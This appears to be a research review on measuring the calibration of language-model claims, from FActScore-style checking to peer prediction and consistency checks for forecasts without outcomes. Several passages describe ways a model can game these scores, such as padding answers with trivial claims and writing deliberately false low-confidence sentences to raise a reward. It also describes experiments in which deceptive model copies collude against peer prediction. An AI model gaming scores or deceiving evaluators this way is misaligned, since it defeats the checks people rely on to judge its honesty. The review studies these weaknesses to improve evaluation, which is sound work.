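Splitters seem to be mostly faithful to the answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. For example, "he joined in 1997" would be unclear on its own. Adding the missing context can fix this, but *DnDScore* (2024) found that the expanded claims overlap more, because each repeats information from the others.

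### How good are the checkers?

Min and colleagues had people check the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT and found that only 58% were supported. Their automated method estimated the percentage of supported claims with an error of less than 2%. They then used it to score 6,500 answers, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand, or $4 each.

An estimate of average accuracy can be right even if many of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose 58 of 100 claims are true, and a checker rejects ten of the true ones and accepts ten of the false ones. The estimate is still 58%, although a fifth of the labels are wrong. These errors may not matter when comparing two models' overall accuracy, but they matter when scoring confidence, because each probability is scored against the label for a particular claim.

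Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, tested the checker on individual sentences. GPT-4o and two people each rated the accuracy of 312 sentences from 0 to 10. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sentences in the same order, was 0.88 between GPT-4o and the people's average rating, almost as high as the 0.91 between the two people. Rank correlation does not measure whether a checker is too lenient, because adding a point to every rating would leave the order unchanged.

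The correction for fallible labels also works for automatic checkers, but training a model against a checker can change the checker's error rates, just as training on human approval can change human raters' error rates. Regular human checks would reveal these changes, but would bring back the expense that the automatic checker was meant to avoid.

### Padding

Even if every claim is checked perfectly, a speaker can improve her average score by choosing easy claims. If she makes four claims and honestly gives each a probability of 0.6, her expected Brier score is 0.24 on each. If she adds sixteen claims to which she honestly gives a probability of 0.99, her expected average falls to 0.056, although she knows nothing more than before.

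Adding up the scores doesn't help, because every further claim adds a penalty and the speaker would do best to say nothing. The reward that gives one point for a correct claim and subtracts the Brier score whether or not the claim is correct has the opposite fault: it encourages the speaker to add claims, especially safe ones. A claim's expected reward is the square of its probability, so the sixteen safe claims would add 15.7 points and the four uncertain ones only 1.4.

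Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Core* that a model can exploit a score like FActScore. They asked a model to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It wrote that he is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. They report that models trained to write this way can easily get more than 80% of their claims accepted without conveying any substantial knowledge.

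Their remedy is a filter between the splitter and the checker. It gives each claim a weight of −ln *P*, where *P* is the claim's probability given only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. A claim true of every person has a weight of 0, and one true of one person in 10,000 has a weight of 9.2. The filter then chooses claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. Repeated claims imply each other, so it keeps only one. Subtracting a small amount from every weight can also remove the obvious claims.

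The filter needs one model to judge implication, another to estimate probabilities, and a list of obvious facts for each type of subject. It also measures surprise rather than importance, so Byrne's shoe size would probably get more weight than his profession. When *DnDScore* applied the filter to models' biographies, most scores changed by no more than 2%, and one method's score fell by almost 4%. Repetition therefore seems to matter much less in ordinary answers than in answers written to exploit the score.

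Another fix could be to subtract the speaker's Brier score from that of a baseline forecaster, much as ForecastBench compares forecasts with market prices. If the speaker's honest probability is *q* and the baseline's is *b*, her expected gain on the claim is (*q* − *b*)². With a baseline of 0.5, she expects to gain 0.01 on each of the four uncertain claims. On the safe claims the baseline is also 0.99, so padding her answer with them leaves her total at 0.04. However, the evaluator must find a sensible baseline for every claim a speaker might make, and a speaker can still seek out claims for which the baseline is poor.

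### Vagueness, omission and selection

A speaker can also avoid errors by being less precise. Byrne was born in 1944. Suppose a model gives that year a probability of 30%, the 1940s 80% and the twentieth century almost 100%. Its expected Brier score is 0.21 for naming the year, 0.16 for naming the decade and nearly zero for naming the century, so the least informative answer has the best expected score.

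Band and colleagues trained a model to express uncertainty and found that 44.5% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.9% for a model trained for factual accuracy. They attribute the higher accuracy to the first model making a larger proportion of less precise claims.

*Core* would filter out the claim about the century if it counted as obvious, but it could keep "the 1940s" and give it as much weight as the exact year. A more complete solution is to set a specific question, here the year of Byrne's birth, and score the probabilities given to all possible years. A speaker who knows only the decade can put 10% on each of its years, for a logarithmic score of 2.30. A speaker who puts 30% on the correct year, 1944, scores 1.20, which is better because lower scores are better. But the evaluator must choose the questions beforehand, and is then no longer grading the paragraph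 the user asked for.

FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions. It scores only the claims that a model makes, so a biography consisting of "Byrne is an engineer" would score 100%. Jiang and colleagues note that evaluators often add a penalty for short answers, but a model can avoid it with padding rather than useful facts. An evaluator could instead list the facts that a good answer should contain and count how many appear. This requires a list for every subject, and people may reasonably disagree about what belongs on it.

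An answer can also mislead by omission, even if every claim in it is true. Suppose it reports that a drug relieved pain in 60% of patients but leaves out that a placebo did so in 58%. The 60% figure would pass a fact-check, yet a reader will probably overestimate the drug. Checking the answer against a list of required facts would reveal the omission only if the list included the placebo result. An evaluator could also have people read the answer, ask them whether the drug works much better than a placebo, and score their responses. That would reveal the problem too, if the evaluator thought of the question.

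### Claims that depend on each other

A speaker who doesn't know how a coin landed can assert both "heads" and "tails" and score 50%, since one of the claims must be right. *Core* also considers the combined claim that the coin landed both ways. This claim is far less probable than the two separate claims would suggest, so it gets more weight than the two of them together. The filter therefore keeps only the combined claim, which is false, and the speaker scores 0.

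Claims in one answer also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses Byrne with another designer, most of the biography it writes will be wrong. This doesn't change the best confidence to give each claim, but it makes a test less informative than the number of claims suggests, as with related forecasting questions. An evaluator should therefore base the margin of error on the number of answers, and may need to collect many more of them.

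### Disputed and partly true claims

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the original method: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. A death toll that historians disagree on violates at least the first and third.

One response is to allow more labels. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model compares each claim with a reference answer and retrieved documents, then labels it supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts as correct, so a true claim missing from the documents is scored like a false one. A speaker who is 90% sure of a claim, but sees only an even chance that the documents cover it, would get the best expected score by reporting 45%. Leaving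 unverifiable claims out of the score would remove that distortion but let a speaker invent uncheckable claims without penalty.

That method uses the labels to set a threshold for filtering later answers. The system measures how similar each document is to the question and to the claim, multiplies the two figures, and takes the highest product among the documents. It removes claims that fall below the threshold, so new answers don't need a checker. But a document can be similar to a claim without supporting it. A claim that Byrne was born in 1949 would look very similar to a document that gives the correct year.

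Zhang and colleagues instead use a scale on which a sentence can be 70% accurate. This captures partial truth but makes confidence ambiguous. A model should report 0.7 if it assigns near-certainty to the sentence being 70% accurate, but also if it assigns a 70% chance to the sentence being entirely right and a 30% chance to its being entirely wrong. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which of these is the case.

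### Grouping answers by meaning

An evaluator who estimates a model's confidence by asking the same question several times must decide which answers agree. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping the answers by meaning, in a method called semantic entropy. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which team Byrne designed cars for in 2000. It answers "Ferrari" four times, "Scuderia Ferrari" three times, "the Ferrari team" once and "McLaren" twice. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty associated with the logarithmic score, is 1.28 if each wording counts as a separate answer. If the answers are grouped by meaning, 80% are Ferrari and 20% are McLaren, and the entropy is 0.50.

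The grouping can fail when answers differ in detail. "Ferrari" implies "an Italian team", but not the reverse, so the two would fall into separate groups even though they agree. Like other measures based on repeated answers, entropy measures only consistency, not accuracy.

A paragraph is harder to score, since two biographies may agree on one fact and differ on the next. An evaluator can turn each atomic claim into a question and ask the model that question repeatedly. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* notes that each claim must make sense on its own, and reports that 13 of its 410 claims did not. Another method, LUQ, generates several complete answers and measures how well they agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues report that LUQ outperformed semantic entropy and similar methods on biographies but took 20 times as long as their own method.

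### Scoring what the reader learns

Band and colleagues score a reader's forecasts instead of the model's text. The reader sees the model's paragraph, then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The researchers call the model calibrated if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. If a paragraph leads her to give Ferrari 75% when asked about Byrne's team in 2000, the logarithmic score (the negative of the reward) is 0.29. If the paragraph mentions only "a leading team" and she spreads her forecast evenly over ten teams, the score is 2.30. Vagueness and omission therefore lower the reward whenever they leave the reader less able to answer. Padding doesn't raise it because it doesn't change her forecast.

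Training has two stages. In the first, the original model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model summarizes them and gives each claim a confidence based on how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% another, the summary should reflect those proportions. The original model then learns to imitate the summaries.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the reader's score. Human readers would be too slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues replace them with two trained models, one to extract possible answers from the paragraph and one to estimate a probability for each. Because the second model estimates each probability separately, the total might exceed 1, and a paragraph could then earn a perfect score by leading the model to give 100% to several rival answers. To prevent this, they subtract a multiple of the gap between the total and 1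 from the score. They prove that if the multiplier is greater than 1, the rule is strictly proper again.

They trained Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions and compared it with a version trained only to include the right answer. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE):

| Test | Trained for accuracy | Trained on the reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
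| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| SciQ (science), simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.439 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, by atomic claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The model trained for accuracy states every answer without hedging, so readers treat its answers as nearly certain and its ECE is close to its error rate. That ECE is easy to beat. A model that answered about 63% of trivia questions correctly could do it by putting "I am 63% sure" before every answer. But Band and colleagues' calibration plots show that their model expressed a wide range of confidence levels on TriviaQA, and that its accuracy rose with its confidence. Human and simulated readers also agreed closely, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to score well with the simulated reader.

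Repeated sampling already provided much of this information. When Band and colleagues generated eight paragraphs for each TriviaQA question and had Claude 2 summarize them, the summaries had an ECE of 0.112, about the same as the trained model's. On SciQ the trained model did better, with an ECE of 0.213 against 0.295 for the summaries. It also needs only one paragraph per question and no second model.

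Scoring the reader avoids the problem of choosing which claims to check, but someone must still choose the questions. In training, each paragraph is tested with one question about its central topic, so a false remark about something else is not penalized. The biographies do test such remarks, and the ECE on them is still 0.266. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew. Someone who knows the subject may discount a confident error that would mislead a beginner, so a model that is calibrated for one reader may not be calibrated for another.

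### A confidence for every sentence

Zhang and colleagues train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, which avoids both splitting the text and simulating a reader. A checker rates each sentence for accuracy, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers divided by 10, the basic reward for a confidence *c* and a rating *f* is

reward = 1 + (*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*))/*R*

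where *R* is a constant that sets the scale. The expected reward is highest when *c* equals the rating that the model expects.

The researchers used two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes sentences with confidences, and a frozen copy of the original model checks them against supplied evidence to calculate the reward. In DPO, the model learns to prefer a paragraph tagged with GPT-4o's ratings to the same paragraph tagged with random wrong ratings. The training data came from WildHallucinations, a collection of subjects that people had asked chatbots about.

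The following results are for Llama-3-8B, which supplied only the confidences for fixed paragraphs. The biographies come from a collection it had not trained on. The ECE is adapted for graded labels, and the rank correlation is between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | WildHallucinations: Brier, ECE, rank correlation | Biographies: Brier, ECE, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.108, 0.060, 0.09 | 0.209, 0.241, 0.01 |
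| LUQ | 0.145, 0.215, 0.57 | 0.200, 0.295, 0.64 |
| GRPO | 0.057, 0.025, 0.57 | 0.085, 0.042, 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.060, 0.050, 0.60 | 0.090, 0.073, 0.66 |

The original model looks well calibrated on WildHallucinations, but its confidence is almost useless for telling which sentences are accurate. LUQ orders the sentences about as well as the trained models do, but its numbers match the ratings poorly. Compared with repeated sampling, training therefore gave the model a faster way to order sentences and much better probabilities. Averaging the trained model's confidence with LUQ's improved the ordering further. On biographies that the model wrote itself, averaging raised the DPO version's rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.73 but worsened its Brier score from 0.092 to 0.111.

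Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on squared and absolute error. On WildHallucinations, the Brier score was 0.057 with the logarithmic reward, 0.070 with squared error and 0.085 with absolute error. They say the logarithmic reward did better partly because it is a proper scoring rule. That may explain its lead over absolute error, but it cannot explain its lead over squared error, which is also strictly proper. A plausible explanation for that lead, which they also mention, is that the logarithmic reward penalizes confident errors more harshly.

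The reward used in practice isn't quite proper, because the published code raises the result to the power of 1.5 to make good and bad answers differ more. A model that is 74% sure of a sentence would do best to write 7 under the plain logarithmic rule, but with this change it does slightly better by writing 8.

A more serious weakness appears when the model also chooses the sentences. Tan and colleagues class this method among those that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration. The code's bonus for accuracy is at most 1.5 points. Under the code's formula, a deliberately false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6 points, more than the average of 28.6 for an honest sentence with a 70% chance of being right. Padding would also raise the reward, because it is an average over sentences.

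The trained models showed no sign of exploiting either weakness. With GRPO, the average answer length fell from 134 words to 131, and the accuracy rating went from 0.72 to 0.73. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each trained version and found no systematic repetition. Training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have helped. These checks covered one collection of subjects, and none measured whether the claims had become vaguer.

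Scoring sentences one at a time also ignores contradictions between them. In one of the paper's examples, the DPO model describes *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling on expert evidence. It gives a confidence of 8 to the false statement that a panel of scientific advisers took over evaluating such evidence. Three sentences later, it gives a confidence of 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge is the gatekeeper. A scoring rule penalizes the first confidence for being too high, but the reward includes no penalty for being confident in two incompatible statements.

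## What can be scored when no outcome will settle the question?

A checker can label the claims in a biography because somebody recorded the facts. Many important questions have no such record, for different reasons.

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can observe in time, or at all. The world's population in 2080 will be known too late to pay a forecaster or train a model today. A certain Roman merchant either could read or could not, but no record of it survives.

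Other questions depend on a condition. "If the government bans this pesticide, will bee numbers recover?" has an outcome only if the ban happens. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about what would have followed a ban that never happened. Causal claims raise a similar problem even when the ban does happen, because its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A randomized trial can measure an average effect over many cases, but a country's adoption of a national policy is a single case. Value judgements, such as whether the ban was fair, may have no answer beyond people's opinions.

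An accurate conditional forecast can mislead anyone who reads it as a causal claim. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either, from 400,000 to 360,000 or from 200,000 to 180,000. If the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones, the correct forecast is 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without, even though the mandate reduces deaths in both kinds of wave.

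Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome. Most compare forecasts with other forecasts, so a useful way to test each one is to ask what it would reward if all the forecasters made the same mistake.

### Answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. The answer then earns

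ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 45% give an answer that people predicted at 30%, each of them earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A second part of the score applies the logarithmic rule to each person's predictions, so that people have a reason to make those honestly too.

The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Suppose museum visitors report whether they enjoyed their visit, and each initially thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of visitors do. A visitor who enjoyed it should give the higher figure a probability of 75% and predict that half of the visitors enjoyed it. A visitor who didn't should predict that a third did. If everyone else is honest, the first visitor expects to score 0.11 by telling the truth and −0.19 by lying.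 The second expects to score 0.05 by telling the truth and −0.28 by lying.

This requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update them correctly. They must draw the same conclusion from their opinions if and only if those opinions are the same. The organiser doesn't need to know the starting beliefs, unlike in the original "peer prediction" method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005). Even under these assumptions, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice if the others are honest.

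The Bayesian truth serum can give a well-informed minority higher scores than the majority. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 65% who think it is expect 90% of people to say yes, and the 35% who know it isn't expect 70% to say yes. "No" is then much more common than predicted and scores 0.87, while "yes" scores −0.24.

If almost nobody knows better, this advantage disappears. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 believe a falsehood, and the average prediction is that 95% of people will choose the falsehood and 5% the truth. The 999 score 0.05 each, and the one person who is right scores −3.9. The serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, which is enough for a question about taste, but it doesn't test whether a belief about a fact is true.

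### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Since each forecaster expects the other team to search for the truth, the easiest way to predict its median should be to do the same.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other does not ensure that they work hard. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers rule out the first two outcomes by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that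 the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

A forecaster also has a reason to leave information out of a forecast if the other team lacks it. Karger and colleagues answer that this situation is rare when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But one person's discovery changes the team's median only if that person convinces many teammates.

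To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, including Covid-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly offered each person a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

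| Basis of the prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Actual outcomes (17 superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, a prize for matching the superforecaster panel worked about as well as a prize for accuracy. Across the full range of forecasts, including estimates of unusually low and high values, it worked slightly but significantly worse. This is good evidence that the method encourages effort, but weaker evidence that it would work on questions without outcomes, because the superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes based on what actually happened. A panel answering a question about the next century would not have that incentive.

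Karger and colleagues then used the method on causal questions. In August 2020 two teams, each of about a dozen people, forecast American deaths from Covid-19 under 13 different policies, assuming that the government introduced each one immediately. This assumption avoids the problem in the mask example, because forecasters don't have to consider why a government would act. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. A combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a forecast of more than 40,000 deaths avoided in 2020.

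Some of the rankings, such as the low one for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, fit later studies. Others fit less well. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later analyses found only weak evidence that such orders worked, although many of the orders analysed were less strict than the one the forecasters ranked. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a later survey, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

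The study also included a forecast that could be checked against the outcome. The pooled median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. The paper describes this total as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but its appendix gives that percentile as 333,000, so the error was larger than that description implies. The gap between the median and the reported total was also more than twice the largest effect that the forecasters attributed to any policy. Part of such an error may cancel when one forecast is subtracted from another, but nobody can check how much.

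Reciprocal scoring rewards a mistake that both teams make. If each team's median is 280,000, a forecaster who says 280,000 gets a perfect score and one who correctly says 379,000 gets a poor one. Skilled forecasters sometimes make the same mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though some experts regard this as a single run of related errors that may not continue.

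Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for long-range risks, as a supplement to scores based on outcomes. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring keeps the teams apart, so neither can learn from the other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead have forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast *r* standing in for the outcome. A person who moves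 the forecast from *p* to *q* earns

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If a forecaster raises the forecast from 50% to 60%, she gains 0.10 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.02 if it is 50%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast gains nothing, so forecasters can't raise their scores by all agreeing on a number in advance and never changing it.

The final forecaster has seen all the earlier contributions. If they contain enough independent evidence, her forecast will be near 100% when the claim is true and near 0% when it is false, so scoring against it is almost the same as scoring against the fact. An earlier forecaster could try to mislead her, but will have little influence if many well-informed people forecast between them. Those too near the end for this to apply receive the flat fee, so they have no incentive to mislead her.

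Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent of each other's once the truth is fixed. Shared mistakes violate the last condition. If everyone has read the same false report and the forecast stands at 90%, a person who knows better and says 30% will lose 0.79 if she fails to persuade later forecasters and they return the final forecast to 90%.

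There is little evidence on how people behave in such markets, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the results for mechanisms of this general kind as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so the market's accuracy is weak evidence that self-resolution works. According to the same work, if traders knew in advance that an ordinary market would settle on its own final price, the market would be a bubble, since nothing outside it would give the price a value.

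### Peer prediction between language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions and have their answers compared automatically, which makes them natural subjects for peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns

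ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before)

If a model's answer raises the probability the expert gives to another model's answer from 10% to 25%, it earns 0.92. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the expert predict how other models will answer, while a deceptive one doesn't. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the models it scores.

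The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. However, the scores came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority.

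Qiu and colleagues also tried other mixtures of honest and deceptive copies. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies earned more when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive copies earned more when two or three were. With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copies usually still earned more, though the results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. The theorem behind the method covers a single model that lies while the rest are honest, but not a group that lies together.

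The results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66 across science, technology and mathematics, and 0.33 across other subjects. It was close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. For individual answers, the highest correlation between peer-prediction score and correctness was 0.19, with an expert of half a billion parameters. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 0.24 as a judge but −0.16 as a peer-prediction expert. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful when the only available judge is far weaker than the models being tested.

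If all the models had learned the same misconception from their training text, an answer that repeated it would help the expert predict the other answers and would earn a good score, even if no one intended to deceive. Shared misconceptions might help explain the poor result for general knowledge, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator can also compare a single forecaster's answers with one another. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. If a forecaster gives 60% to each and will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on either, someone can sell her both for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. The evaluator can calculate her 20-cent loss without waiting for the outcome.

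Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In their version, the trader earns more for correcting a price by a larger ratio. If a forecaster gives *p* to an event and *n* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*))

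When two probabilities should add up to 100%, forecasts of 50% and 60% allow a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also off by ten points in total, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the same gap is more serious near certainty.

They used ten kinds of check. For example, two paraphrases of a question should get the same probability, and an event should be no more likely than something it implies. Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the forecaster's other answers. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of an election this year, and a 40% chance that the government wins if there is one, should give a 20% chance that there is an election and the government wins it. An evaluator can therefore test a conditional forecast even if the condition never occurs, though only against the forecaster's other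 answers.

The researchers applied the checks to forecasters built from eight language models of 2024, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation across forecasters was above 0.9, while others were not very informative. The forecasters were few and closely related, and the researchers left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Consistency helped to rank the models of that time, perhaps because a more capable model is better at both tasks.

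In a study by Paleka and colleagues, making a forecaster more consistent did not make it more accurate. Their system asks related questions and adjusts the forecasts until no trader could profit from the differences. It improved on the consistency checks it was designed to pass, but not on other checks or in its Brier score. A theorem guarantees that every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate overall, but the alternative can be less accurate on a single question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will occur and a 60% chance that it won't. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the summed Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50 whatever happens, but if the event occurs, the score on the original question alone worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

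A coherent forecaster can be wrong about everything. He could invent a detailed history of the next 30 years and give 100% to whatever happens in it and 0% to everything else. His forecasts for every event and its negation would add up to 1, his conditional forecasts would be consistent wherever the condition occurs in his story, and no trader could guarantee a profit from him. If none of the events he predicted occurred, his Brier score on them would be 1, the worst possible. A mistake that everyone shared would pass consistency checks as long as everyone held it coherently. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will be able to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

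### Creating outcomes that can be observed

Another approach is to replace the question with one that will be settled sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a country will have nuclear weapons by 2050. She also gives a 40% chance that it will expel inspectors by 2028, and says that the chance of weapons is 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. These forecasts are consistent, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. In 2028 the 40% can be scored against the outcome, and if every forecaster was wrong about the inspectors, they will all score badly. But the 60% and the 10% will remain untested, so a shared mistake about what an expulsion implies would not affect anyone's score until 2050.

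Good short-range scores would be more reassuring if we knew they predicted good long-range scores. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in this area. The study covers human forecasters, so even if its results generalize to other subjects, they don't show how well AI systems forecast over decades.

Conditional forecasts are easier to test, because some conditions do occur. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI, which runs ForecastBench, found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and is preparing a new test. Forecasters might build causal forecasts from many conditional ones. In the mask example, a forecaster who gave separate figures for severe and mild waves would correctly show the mandate saving lives in both. Ten such yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, which is too many for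 a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company has tried something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if every forecaster overlooks the same important factor.

FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, to observe causal effects directly. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play from the same position as often as they like. Suppose a city survives in 700 of 1,000 replays if its ruler builds a wall and in 550 of 1,000 if she doesn't. The wall raises the chance of survival by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. A forecaster who predicted a rise of 40 points would be wrong, even if every other forecaster agreed.

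Replays also produce many outcomes for each forecast, so researchers can compare a stated probability with a measured frequency. They can also test ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same game. The results, which FRI has not yet reported, could show whether an AI that forecasts well in general also distinguishes causes from associations. Real economies and epidemics are harder to forecast than Freeciv, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both. This would need testing, and the game would not reveal a mistake that all forecasters make about real epidemics.
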